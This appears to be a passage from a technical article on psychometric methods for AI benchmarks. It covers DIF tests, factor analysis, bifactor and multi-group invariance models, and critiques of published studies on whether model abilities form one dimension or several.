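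If the log-likelihood is −808.1 for the separate version and −812.4 for the shared one, G² is 8.6. The separate version has two extra parameters, so the p-value is about .014. Allowing only b to differ between groups tests for uniform DIF, and allowing a to differ as well tests for non-uniform DIF.

This test uses the data most fully, but it requires the item response model to be right. If the added items measure planning as well as general ability, an item response model with one θ is wrong for both versions. The test also needs enough AI models in each group to estimate the parameters. Wrong anchors are a problem for this test too. Chen and colleagues note that anchors with DIF raise the false-alarm rate for the other items and make real DIF harder to find.

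| Method | Ability measure | Non-uniform DIF | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantel-Haenszel | Bands of scores | Often missed | First look at items, especially with few models |
| Logistic regression | Score or estimate of θ | Detected through the interaction | Items where the gap may change with ability, or groups that overlap |
| SIBTEST | Anchor score, corrected for error | Needs the crossing version | Bundles of added items |
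| Likelihood ratio | θ, estimated from the anchors along with the item parameters | Detected if a can differ | Trusted anchors and many models |

### Size, significance and sixty tests at once

A statistical test checks whether an effect is distinguishable from zero, and in a large enough sample even trivial effects are. In Briggs's sample of 1,500 students, eight of the 31 items had significant DIF at the 5% level, but five of those eight had negligible DIF by the ETS thresholds. The worked item has only 90 models, so the test may miss even a large effect. The evaluator should therefore report the estimated DIF and its confidence interval for every item, including those that the test doesn't flag.

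The ETS thresholds come from tests of people, where DIF is usually small, so they may not separate items usefully for AI models. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, nearly all the items were classed as "large". The thresholds are still a convenient common unit, but an evaluator might do better to choose a threshold based on how much the DIF changes the published score. If the battery has 560 equally weighted items, an item whose DIF adds 20 points to reasoning models' success rate raises their overall score by 0.04 points. Sixty such items raise it by 2.1 points, which could change a ranking.

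The chi-square approximation is also doubtful when each band has few models. The evaluator can replace it with a simulated cutoff, similar to An and Kim's parametric bootstrap. The simulated matrices should keep the real data's group sizes, differences in ability between groups, and empty cells, and the evaluator should repeat any purification on each matrix. The evaluator then flags an item only if its real statistic is more extreme than 95% of its simulated statistics.

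That still leaves about three false flags expected among 60 items without DIF. A stricter cutoff is the 95th percentile of the largest statistic among all 60 items in each simulated matrix. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses cutoffs of this kind, from 5,000 simulated matrices, to look for DIF between developers on HarmBench. If every item had the same precision as the worked item, the cutoff would be about 0.97 in log-odds for a single item and about 1.65 for all 60. The worked item, at 0.91, would not be flagged under either cutoff.

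Guarding against any false flag makes real differences harder to detect. When the purpose is to choose items for further study, the evaluator can instead control the share of flags that are false with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/60, the next with 0.05 × 2/60, and so on. The evaluator then finds the largest p-value that passes its threshold and flags every item up to and including that one. For example, if the tenth smallest p-value is .008, it passes its threshold of 0.05 × 10/60 = .0083, so all ten items get flags. Under the strict rule that divides 5% by 60, each would need a p-value below .0008.

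Both corrections depend on correct p-values or simulations. If the evaluator simulates unrelated models but 40 of the real ones are fine-tunes of the same base, the cutoffs will be too low. The simulation needs to give related models the same item-specific quirks and estimate the size of those quirks from the real data. Simulation also can't fix bad anchors, because the statistical model that generates the data assumes the anchors favour neither group at equal ability.

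### Chatbots compared with students

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* shows how these choices work in practice. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared chatbots with students on two multiple-choice tests. One was a 22-item high school chemistry test that 931 students took, and the other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam with more than 4,800 test takers. The six chatbots came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and included GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Each chatbot took each test 20 times in separate sessions, giving 120 sets of answers per test.

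The researchers matched students and chatbots on their score from all the other items and removed students whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range. In the Mantel-Haenszel test, they used up to four score bands and flagged items with a p-value below .05 and at least moderate DIF. In the logistic regression, they also required McFadden's R², a measure of fit, to improve by at least 0.035.

| Test | Items | Flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | Flagged by logistic regression |
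|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 22 | 17 | 10 |
| Entrance exam | 40 | 29 | 10 |

To count false alarms, they replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen students and repeated the analysis 50 times. Their counts don't support the sharp contrast they drew between a noisy Mantel-Haenszel and a reliable logistic regression. On the entrance exam, Mantel-Haenszel flagged 67 of 2,000 item tests, or 3.4%, which is below the nominal 5%. Logistic regression flagged none there, but on the chemistry test it flagged three items 8 to 11 times each in 50 runs. The stricter size requirement for logistic regression probably explains much of the difference in the number of flags.

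This check also does not account for the most serious problem in the data, which is that the 120 sets of chatbot answers come from only six models, while the 60 students are all separate test takers. If two runs of the same chatbot have a correlation of 0.5 on an item at equal ability, the 120 runs provide about as much information as 11 unrelated test takers. A fairer placebo would use six students and simulate 20 slightly different copies of each, and it would probably produce many more false alarms.

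For all 20 items that both methods flagged, the paper lists a different favoured group under each method. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat this as a disagreement between the methods, but a reversed sign is more likely. For example, 92% of students and 48% of chatbots got chemistry item 6 right, although the chatbots did slightly better on the test as a whole. Yet the Mantel-Haenszel results list the item as favouring chatbots. The mistake is easy to make, because software packages differ on which group goes in the numerator of the odds ratio. Briggs's tutorial also states the rule one way and applies it the other way. An evaluator should check the sign by hand on an item with an obvious gap.

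The logistic regression results agree with the raw gaps on the chemistry items. Two chemistry experts read the flagged items and found that chatbots did relatively well where students often have a misconception, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms, and relatively badly on items with diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations. The experts knew which group each flagged item favoured and didn't read the unflagged items, so their explanations are hypotheses. The researchers acknowledge that some of the DIF may arise because the test measures several abilities. Reading diagrams is plausibly one of them.

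For stable results, they recommend testing only items whose correlation with the rest of the test is at least .20. The three unstable chemistry items had correlations of .04 to .11. This rule is sensible for finding faulty exam questions, but an evaluator looking for a new dimension shouldn't apply it. An added item that depends mostly on planning may correlate weakly with a battery that contains no planning, and the rule would exclude it from the analysis.

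### The same benchmark in several languages

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) studied translated items with far more models. They ran 102 models on grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages and 103 models on a version of MMLU in seven languages. All the models were open and had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The groups are languages, and the same models appear in each group.

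Most of the analysis compares whole rankings of items instead of testing each item individually. The researchers fitted item response models separately in each language and checked whether the items that were hard in one language were also hard in the others. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. For the mathematics problems, W was 0.54 for difficulty in the Rasch model but only 0.19 for discrimination in the two-parameter model.

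Comparing rankings avoids the choice of anchors, because adding a constant to every difficulty in one language leaves the order unchanged. An evaluator could use it to compare old and new models quickly. But whether a shift in difficulty changes the ranking depends on how closely the items are spaced. If ten items are spaced two logits apart, six of them can become a logit easier without changing the order. Tiny shifts will scramble the order when hundreds of items have nearly the same difficulty. A low W also doesn't identify which items to inspect.

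Dhar and colleagues therefore tested individual items too. They used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty rankings as anchors to place each language on the English scale. They then tested the remaining items for a shift in difficulty, using the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. On average across languages, 48.3% of the tested mathematics items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items had significant DIF relative to English. The average shifts were 1.14 logits for mathematics and 1.50 logits for MMLU.

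These rates are probably somewhat too high. The standard errors are calculated as if the models were unrelated, but a pool of popular small models is likely to contain many related ones. The test also allows only difficulty to change, even though discrimination was much less stable across languages, so some of the apparent shifts in difficulty may be non-uniform DIF. Still, shifts of more than a logit are too large to dismiss as noise from 100 models.

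For Swahili, 63% of the tested mathematics items and 69% of the tested MMLU items had DIF, so a method cannot safely assume that most items are free of it. The conclusion that Swahili changes these specific items depends on the anchors, which the researchers chose because their rankings were stable. The anchors could keep their rankings across languages and still become harder as a group in Swahili, and the added difficulty would then appear in the analysis as lower model ability.

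## Looking for an extra dimension inside each group

To find out whether the 12 planning items share a dimension, the evaluator has to look for residual correlations inside each group. Pooling the groups can make a dimension appear that exists in neither of them.

Suppose conventional models pass each of two items 30% of the time, reasoning models pass each 90% of the time, and within each group, passing one item is unrelated to passing the other. If the groups are the same size, the overall pass rate is 60%, so each item has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Both groups' pass rates differ from the overall rate by 0.3 on both items, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The pooled correlation is 0.09/0.24, or about 0.38. With 12 such items, a pooled factor analysis would yield one dimension accounting for 43% of the variance. A model's score on that dimension would mostly reflect which group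 the model belongs to.

Pooling can also hide a real association. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) gives an example from language models working in African languages, where researchers correlated two statistics about a model's internal representations with the same outcome. The pooled correlations were .296 for the first statistic and −.009 for the second. Controlling for language changed them to .061 and −.127. An analyst who relied on the pooled correlations would have kept the first statistic, even though the second had the stronger association after controlling for language.

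In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), language models played mental health patients and filled in a questionnaire. When the researchers pooled answers from several models, a single factor fitted badly in all 12 demographic cohorts. When they analysed models separately, it fitted acceptably in nine cohorts for Gemini 3 Flash and in nine for GLM-4.7. Pooling does not fully explain the poor fit, because one factor still failed in every cohort for two other models analysed alone.

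The evaluator can analyze each group separately, or subtract each group's average on each item and then combine the groups. Combining them gives more precise correlations but dilutes a dimension that varies in only one group. With either method, if the reasoning models come from three developers with different strengths, the differences between developers will still create correlations among the items.

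### Parallel analysis

Factor analysts often count dimensions from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance that one dimension accounts for, in units of one item's variance. With 12 unrelated items and unlimited data, all 12 eigenvalues would be 1. In a small sample, chance correlations push the largest well above 1.

Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, estimates how large eigenvalues can get by chance. As Kearns (2025) describes it in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the analyst simulates random data of the same size as the real data and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the one at the same rank in the random data. A common cutoff is the 95th percentile over many simulations. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) used 500 simulations.

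In the earlier example, the planning items had correlations of about .17 among conventional models at equal θ. With 12 items, the largest eigenvalue is then 1 + 11 × .17 = 2.9. The cutoff is roughly 2 with 60 models, so parallel analysis should find the dimension. With 20 models the cutoff is roughly 3, and parallel analysis could easily miss the dimension. If planning varied half as much inside the group, the correlation would be .06 and the eigenvalue 1.7, which is below the cutoff even with 60 models. Finding no extra dimension in a small group is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

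Standard parallel analysis can also miss a second dimension when the first is very strong. *One Capability or Many* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks for AI, reports eigenvalues of 9.53 and 0.91 against cutoffs of 1.79 and 1.57, so it keeps one factor. But eigenvalues always add up to the number of benchmarks, so a large first one leaves less for the rest. The cutoff of 1.57 comes from random data with no factors, where the variance is spread more evenly.

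A better comparison for the second factor is data simulated with exactly one factor. *GENSTRAT* (2026) uses this approach to analyse how 12 models play strategic games. The second factor accounted for 16% of the variance, below the 18% cutoff from the one-factor simulations. With only 12 models, the test could have detected only a strong second factor.

### Residual correlations

Parallel analysis estimates the number of dimensions but doesn't show which items belong to them. To find those items, analysts can use Q3, a statistic that the psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. They fit a statistical model with one trait, then subtract the predicted chance of success from each response, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. If an AI model had a 50% chance of solving an item, its residual is 0.5 if it succeeds and −0.5 if it fails. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals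 across the AI models in a group.

For the planning items, θ should come from the 500 old items. If the analyst estimates θ from the 12 planning items instead, it will reflect most of the planning skill, and Q3 will be close to zero. For unrelated items, Q3 will average about −1/11 = −.09, because a model's residuals on the 12 items must sum to roughly zero.

Pooling the groups also distorts Q3. A single curve fitted to all the models underestimates how often reasoning models succeed on items that are easier for them, so the residuals on those items correlate across the whole sample.

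The pattern of residual correlations gives a clue to their cause. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, work out what happens when an analysis leaves out a trait. If items 1 and 2 depend on it with strengths b₁ and b₂, their residual covariance is

b₁ × b₂ × (variance of the trait)

For three items with strengths of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 and a trait variance of 1, the pairwise covariances are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.10. A missing trait therefore produces a block of related items, with the largest covariances among the items that depend on it most. If two items share a reading passage, usually only that pair has a noticeably large covariance.

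However, the block doesn't show what the missing trait is. It could be how well a model follows the required answer format, which is one of Hardy and colleagues' examples and would be a nuisance dimension in most ability tests. A single large value also means little, because sixty added items make 1,770 pairs, and a test at the 5% level would flag about 89 of them by chance.

### Predicting held-out responses

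Another approach is to fit models with one, two, three or more traits and see which predicts best. The analyst lets every item depend on every trait and estimates the loadings from the data. Models with more traits always fit the data used to fit them at least as well, so the analyst has to compare the models on held-out responses.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies this method to 134 models and 5,055 items from safety benchmarks. Adding a second trait raised the log-likelihood of held-out responses by 14,718, a third by another 6,794 and a fourth by another 2,286. The gains shrank each time, but there was no clear point at which to stop adding traits. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters, was best with two traits.

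Better prediction doesn't prove that a trait varies inside a group. In the example with pass rates of 30% and 90%, an analyst who knows nothing about a model would give it a 60% chance on the second item. If the model solved the first item, it is probably a reasoning model, and its chance on the second rises to 75%. The prediction improves although the items are unrelated within both groups.

Related models cause a similar problem if some are in the fitting data and others are in the test data. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, avoided this by holding out one whole model family at a time. They tested 54 open models from 23 families on 13 tasks adapted from human psychology, and sorted the tasks beforehand into five groups, such as working memory and cognitive control. These groups did not improve prediction more reliably than random groups of the same sizes. An evaluator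 who labels 12 items "planning" could likewise test whether that group improves prediction more reliably than random groups of 12 items.

The fitted traits also have no fixed directions, so an analyst can rotate them into new combinations that fit equally well. *One Capability or Many* warns about varimax, a common rotation that keeps the traits uncorrelated. When every benchmark depends on one strong general ability, varimax spreads that ability over several axes, which can make it look like several separate skills.

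### Bifactor models

A bifactor model keeps general ability separate by design. Every item depends on a general trait g and on at most one specific trait s:

log-odds of success = a_g × g + a_s × s − d

For the evaluator's battery, all 560 items would depend on g, and the 12 planning items would also depend on s. g and s are assumed to be uncorrelated, so s is the part of planning skill that general ability doesn't predict. If the planning items load substantially on s within a group, they share something in that group that the rest of the battery doesn't measure.

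That something could still be a leaked answer key or a prompt template. Hardy and colleagues also note that in human data, bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor and absorb correlations that have other causes. Whether they do the same with data from AI models is unknown. A useful control is to shuffle the items' labels and refit the bifactor model. If 12 random items support a specific trait nearly as well as the planning items do, the good fit comes from the bifactor model's flexibility.

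### A dimension named after one developer

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a second dimension that appears closely tied to one company. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variance. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half the variance. The second was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis.

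| Benchmark | Weight on the second component |
|---|---|
| The Agent Company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | −0.26 |
| VPCT | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | −0.35 |

The post's author first described the component as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and maths. A colleague recognised this as a description of Claude, Anthropic's line of models. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the nickname "Claudiness". The component doesn't simply separate reasoning models from conventional ones, because GPT-5 and GPT-4o are both at the low end.

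Claudiness could be a trait that varies among models from each company, or it could be a profile shared by one company's models. If it is a trait, then among equally capable Claude models, those that do better on The Agent Company should also tend to do better on OSWorld and worse on VideoMME, and the same should hold among OpenAI's models. If it is only a company profile, these correlations will disappear once the analyst subtracts each developer's average. Epoch AI reports no such test, and the lists of models with extreme scores fit both explanations.

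Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which may also have strengthened the component. If a Claude model's nearest neighbours are mostly other Claude models, the estimate will reproduce the family's profile.

A developer profile matters for DIF even if it isn't a trait. Suppose half the reasoning models in a sample are Claude models and none of the conventional ones are. Added agentic tasks will then tend to favour reasoning models over conventional ones of equal general capability, and the evaluator could mistake Anthropic's priorities for an effect of reasoning training.

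### Six structures for 4,000 models

Hardy and colleagues analysed a much larger sample, the 4,287 models submitted to the Open LLM Leaderboard by March 2025. The leaderboard's six benchmarks cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics, instruction following and two kinds of reasoning. The researchers used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst first specifies which items depend on which traits, then tests how well that structure reproduces the correlations between items. They drew 400 random samples of items and fitted six structures to each.

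The table gives the median results. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 if a structure reproduces the correlations perfectly, and the usual standard for good fit is .95. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a structure ranks a correct held-out response above an incorrect one, and guessing would give .50.

| Structure | CFI | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One unrelated ability per benchmark | .31 | .90 |
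| One general ability | .70 | .87 |
| Benchmark abilities that all depend on a general one | .76 | .89 |
| One ability per benchmark, free to correlate | .76 | .55 |
| Bifactor | .80 | .91 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific abilities | .86 | .58 |

The most flexible structure fits the correlations best but predicts little better than guessing, a sign of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues prefer the ordinary bifactor model because it does well on both fit and prediction, though it predicts only slightly better than a structure with six unrelated abilities, which reaches .90. None of the structures meets the usual standard for CFI. The researchers caution that such standards come from much smaller samples, but they also found items that remained correlated under every structure.

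Their other checks cast doubt on most of the specific abilities. Flexible structures still fitted well after the researchers shuffled which items belonged to which benchmark, so the benchmark labels explain only part of what the items share. The bifactor model's specific scores had reliabilities of .68 for instruction following and .62 for mathematics, but those for the other four benchmarks were mostly noise, with reliabilities of .29 or less.

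Hardy and colleagues also broke down the variance in benchmark scores by source. Differences between contributors (the people and organisations that submitted the models) accounted for 8.6%, model architecture for 4.2%, and type of post-training for 1.9%. Contributors probably differ in their data and training recipes, but the category also reflects other differences, such as how well they document their models, so the 8.6% doesn't measure a causal effect.

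This 8.6% comes from some contributors having better models across all the benchmarks, so it strengthens the general factor in a pooled analysis. A profile like Claudiness would appear in the interaction between contributor and benchmark, which accounted for 3.7%. The interaction between post-training and benchmark accounted for 4.9%. Both are small, but a general factor leaves little variance for a second dimension, and group profiles could make up much of what is left.

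The researchers then estimated how training affects each ability. Instruction tuning with a chat template raised the ability specific to the instruction-following benchmark by 1.82 and lowered the one specific to MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, by 1.03. These estimates assume that every item works the same way for all the models. If the chat template made some items easier to parse, that would appear in the estimates as a gain in ability. The researchers didn't test the items for DIF between types of training, so they can't distinguish a change in ability from a change in how the items work.

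### Other batteries, other counts

Studies of other batteries have found between one and three dimensions. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and all ten benchmarks loaded on it above .76. In a much smaller sample, scores on a test of visual patterns correlated at only .09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. The one-factor result therefore describes these ten benchmarks, and models may still differ in abilities that the benchmarks don't measure.

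Adding safety benchmarks produces a second dimension. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) fitted an item response model with several traits to the answers of 100 open models on more than 34,000 questions. Six of the 16 benchmarks were reasoning tests and ten came from a safety suite. The fit did not use these labels, but it found two abilities, general reasoning and safety. BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated .85 with reasoning and −.06 with safety. Many of its questions require the model to keep track of who did what, so a low score may reflect poor reasoning rather than bias.

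Some of the evidence for BenchMIRT is weaker than it looks. BenchMIRT predicted 79% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 70% for a method that assumed each model would do as well on every question as on the whole benchmark. That method ignores differences in difficulty between questions, so the improvement doesn't show that two abilities predict better than one. Ai2 did find the same two abilities each time it repeated the analysis, but a difference between models with and without safety training would also appear each time.

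*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* divides safety into three factors. Only 134 of its 192 models had complete enough scores on all eight benchmarks for the factor analysis. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

- **Refusal strictness.** Three benchmarks of harmful requests, including HarmBench, fall at one end. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, falls at the other.
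- **Truthfulness.** TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer define this factor, which is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- **Contextual harm.** AdvBench and Health-ORSC define this factor, which has a correlation of .65 with refusal strictness.

The third factor may be partly an effect of scoring. Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and Health-ORSC score answers by matching strings of text. The others use a trained classifier, another language model or a similarity measure. A model that refuses in unusual words could lose points on both string-matched benchmarks for the same reason. An evaluator could test this by rescoring the two benchmarks with a language model and checking whether the factor remains.

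The statistical evidence for three factors is also mixed. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. A third version, applied to individual items, gave an upper bound of 22, which the paper attributes to having far more items than models. The paper concludes that there are at least two safety abilities and that the data are not enough to tell whether there is a third.

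### Why the counts disagree

Most of these studies include both very weak and very strong models. Strong models do better than weak ones on nearly everything, so a wide range of ability makes the first factor larger and a second one harder to detect.

Suppose five benchmarks depend on planning and five on recall, and all ten depend equally on general ability. Planning and recall each contribute a variance of 0.6 to the scores on their benchmarks, and noise contributes 0.4. Planning, recall and general ability are unrelated. The table compares a sample that has a narrow range of general ability with one that has a wide range.

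| Standard deviation of general ability | Correlation within a set of five | Correlation between the sets | Variance on the first factor | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .80 | .50 | 67% | 1.7 |
| 3 | .96 | .90 | 93% | 0.3 |

With 150 models, parallel analysis would require a second eigenvalue of about 1.4. It would find two dimensions in the narrow sample and one in the wide sample, although planning and recall vary by the same amount in both.

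Real data follow this pattern. Kearns found an average correlation of .64 among 19 reasoning tasks. Removing the effect of model size lowered the average to .48 and the largest eigenvalue from 11.7 to 9.3, and parallel analysis then suggested six factors instead of five. Hou and colleagues' first component correlated at about .80 with the logarithm of model size. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of .73 between benchmarks and warned that wide ranges of release dates raise such correlations. Its results for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and those two models would rank the same way on almost any test.

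The size of the first factor doesn't determine how many factors an analysis will keep. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that its parallel analysis kept three factors, even though one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, close to the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found. In some of its tests, using two traits or more than three gave better predictions than using three. The number to keep depends on the sample, the battery and what the analyst wants to do with the traits.

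Testing a factor in random subsamples doesn't separate differences within groups from differences between them. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a single creativity factor in 83 models and recovered it in 500 random subsets of 60. This shows that the factor doesn't depend on a few unusual models. But each subset had roughly the same mixture of old and new, weak and strong models as the full sample, so the factor could still come from differences between those groups.

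Only one of these studies of AI abilities analysed generations separately, and none analysed reasoning and conventional models separately. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) divided models into four eras and analysed the same four benchmarks in each. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those from September 2024 on, when reasoning models appeared. This decline could mean that abilities are becoming more separate.

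The samples are far too small to show that, as Krakauer acknowledges. The three eras contain eight, seven and four models. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would explain a little over 60% of the variance on average, so the 64% in the latest era isn't evidence even of a general factor. Hardy and colleagues' dataset and Ai2's are larger, but both stop in March 2025, about six months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, and probably contain too few reasoning models to analyze separately.

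## Comparing the two explanations in a multi-group factor model

DIF tests compare the groups' success rates, while factor analysis within a group uses the correlations between items. A multi-group factor model uses both. The evaluator fits one formula to the responses of conventional and reasoning models together, and chooses which parameters must be equal in the two groups.

### The invariance sequence

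Psychometricians usually add the equalities in a fixed order and check at each step whether the fit gets noticeably worse.

| Step | What must be equal in both groups | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure (configural invariance) | Which items depend on which traits | The items measure different traits in the two groups, so scores have no common meaning |
| Equal loadings (metric invariance) | Structure and loadings | Success rises faster with the trait in one group, which is non-uniform DIF |
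| Equal thresholds (scalar invariance) | Structure, loadings and thresholds | An item is easier for one group at the same level of the trait, which is uniform DIF |

A pass-fail item has one threshold, the d in the earlier formulas. A refusal graded from 1 to 5 would have four.

*Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017), which applied the sequence to countries and income groups, gives a common rule for samples of more than 300. A step fails if the CFI drops by .010 or more and the RMSEA, a measure of misfit adjusted for the number of estimated parameters, rises by .015 or more. If only a few items are responsible, the analyst can give each group its own parameters for those items and continue. *Evaluating a scale of excessive mind wandering among males and females* describes a plan to do this for categorical items when comparing people with and without attention-deficit/hyperactivity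 disorder. According to the crowdworker study, the groups' averages on a trait remain comparable if at least two of its items keep equal thresholds across groups.

The rule is poorly suited to the evaluator's problem. Groups of AI models are usually much smaller than 300. A battery of 560 items also has 156,520 item pairs, so shifts on 12 items will barely change an index that summarises the misfit of the whole battery. A likelihood-ratio test on the thresholds of the added items is more informative.

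The structure step can also fail when the groups share the same structure. Planning may seem to be missing from the structure for reasoning models just because nearly all of them plan well enough to solve the items, so differences in planning barely affect their scores. The evaluator should let the spread of each trait differ between groups before concluding that the groups have different structures.

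Unequal loadings have a similar problem. We can't tell from a pass-fail result how much randomness went into it, so item response models use the same amount for every item. If one ambiguous prompt makes reasoning models' answers twice as noisy, that item's loading and threshold will both look half as large in that group.

Equal loadings may be hard to achieve. In Dhar and colleagues' comparison of languages, discriminations were much less stable than difficulties. Noise doesn't fully explain this difference, because parameters estimated from separate halves of the model pool agreed strongly within each language. Evaluators should therefore check the loadings before interpreting the thresholds.

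The evaluator can't tell from a failed threshold test which explanation is right. Suppose the evaluator fits a single trait, θ, but the 12 added items also depend on planning, which reasoning models are better at. One trait may still fit both groups about equally well, so the structure step passes, and the loadings may pass too. The thresholds of the 12 items then fail, as they would if all 12 had leaked to every reasoning model. To learn more, the evaluator has to add planning to the structure and check whether the thresholds still differ.

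### Three rival models

Let G be 1 for reasoning models and 0 for conventional ones, and let s be an item's own shift, where a positive s means the item is easier for reasoning models. In all the statistical models below, the 500 old items have equal parameters in both groups and depend only on θ.

| Model | Log-odds of success on an added item | What differs between groups, apart from θ |
|---|---|---|
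| Item-shift | a₁θ − d + sG | Twelve shifts, one for each item |
| Extra-dimension | a₁θ + a₂η − d | The average and spread of η |
| Mixed | a₁θ + a₂η − d + sG | The average and spread of η, and a few shifts |

The item-shift model has a loading, a threshold and a shift for each of the 12 added items, for a total of 36 parameters. The extra-dimension model has two loadings and a threshold for each of these items, plus the average and spread of η among reasoning models, for a total of 38. Neither model is a special case of the other, so a likelihood-ratio test can't compare them directly.

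Unlike the DIF model, the extra-dimension model implies that the added items correlate within groups and that a single difference between the groups explains all 12 shifts. The evaluator can test these two claims separately by fitting a model that has both η and 12 free shifts. This model has 49 parameters, because the free shifts make it unnecessary to estimate a group difference in the mean of η.

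The table gives hypothetical results for 60 AI models in each group. For BIC, lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood above the item-shift model | BIC above the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-shift | 36 | 0 | 88 |
| Extra-dimension | 38 | 42 | 13 |
| Mixed, with one shift | 39 | 51 | 0 |
| η with 12 free shifts | 49 | 56 | 38 |

Adding η to the item-shift model raises the log-likelihood by 56, which is strong evidence that the items share something within the groups. The usual chi-square table doesn't apply to this comparison, because the spread of η has no meaning when no item depends on it. The evaluator should simulate data from the item-shift model to find out how large an improvement can arise by chance.

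Replacing the 12 free shifts with one group difference in η lowers the log-likelihood by 14, giving G² = 28 with 11 degrees of freedom (p = .003). A lead in planning therefore can't explain all 12 shifts. Giving one item its own shift recovers 9 of the 14 points. The remaining G² is 10 with 10 degrees of freedom, about what chance would produce. In this example, the added items measure a new dimension on which reasoning models lead, and one of those items also has DIF.

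### Shifts in proportion to loadings

The restriction that the likelihood-ratio test checks is

shift = a₂ × gap

As in the earlier derivation, the gap is the reasoning models' lead in η beyond what their θ predicts. In this equation, the loadings a₂ come from the correlations among items within each group, while the shifts come from the difference between the groups. If the shifts have 12 unrelated causes, there is no reason to expect them to follow the pattern of the loadings.

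Suppose the gap is 1 and four of the items have these results:

| Item | Loading on η | Observed shift, in logits | Shift that the gap predicts | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Items 1 to 3 are easier for reasoning models only because those models plan better. Item 4 hardly depends on planning but is one logit easier for them, so it has DIF of its own. An ordinary DIF test that matches on θ would find more DIF in item 4 than in items 1 and 2 and less than in item 3, but it would not show that the cause differs for item 4.

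DIF is harder to locate on an item with a high loading. Suppose item 3 had a shift of 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the evaluator estimated the gap by least squares from items 1 to 3. The estimate would be 1.5, and the extra logit on item 3 would appear as residuals of about −0.2, −0.4 and 0.4 on items 1, 2 and 3. With more planning items, the correct gap would be easier to identify.

The test also needs items with different loadings. If every planning item had a loading of 0.8, a gap of 1 would make each of them 0.8 logits easier, but an answer format that favored reasoning models equally on every item could produce the same result. The evaluator should include items that demand a lot of planning and items in the same format that demand almost none.

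Even then, the test may fail to reject proportional shifts when they're wrong if the sample is small. Suppose four of the 12 items have a loading of 0.4, four have 0.8 and four have 1.2, but all 12 have the same shift of 0.8. With 60 AI models in each group and one attempt per item, the test would detect the discrepancy only about 40% of the time, even if the evaluator knew the loadings exactly. With 20 attempts per item, it would nearly always detect it. These figures use the same assumptions as the earlier table of detectable DIF.

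No amount of data can distinguish the two explanations if the shifts are exactly proportional to the loadings. In their 2026 review of DIF methods, Wallin and Huang show that when every item's shift is its loading times a constant, the analyst can move the shifts into the trait's average without changing the probability of any response. Their formula has one trait, but the same algebra applies to η. The data therefore can't rule out that 12 proportional shifts are 12 separate cases of DIF, but that explanation requires 11 coincidences, while the extra dimension explains all the shifts with one number.

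The test also can't tell planning skill from exposure to leaked items, which would produce proportional shifts too if it varied among reasoning models.

### Fixing the scales

To fix the scales, analysts usually set the means of θ and η to 0 and their standard deviations to 1 among conventional models, then estimate the means and standard deviations for reasoning models. This works for θ because the 500 old items have the same parameters in both groups, which puts the groups on a common scale.

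No old item depends on η, so only the added items can put η on the same scale across groups. At least one of them must be an anchor, meaning an item with no shift of its own. Otherwise, the evaluator can't tell whether reasoning models have more η or all the items are easier for them. With only one anchor, the other 11 items can have any shifts, so the evaluator can't test proportionality. Each additional anchor allows one more check.

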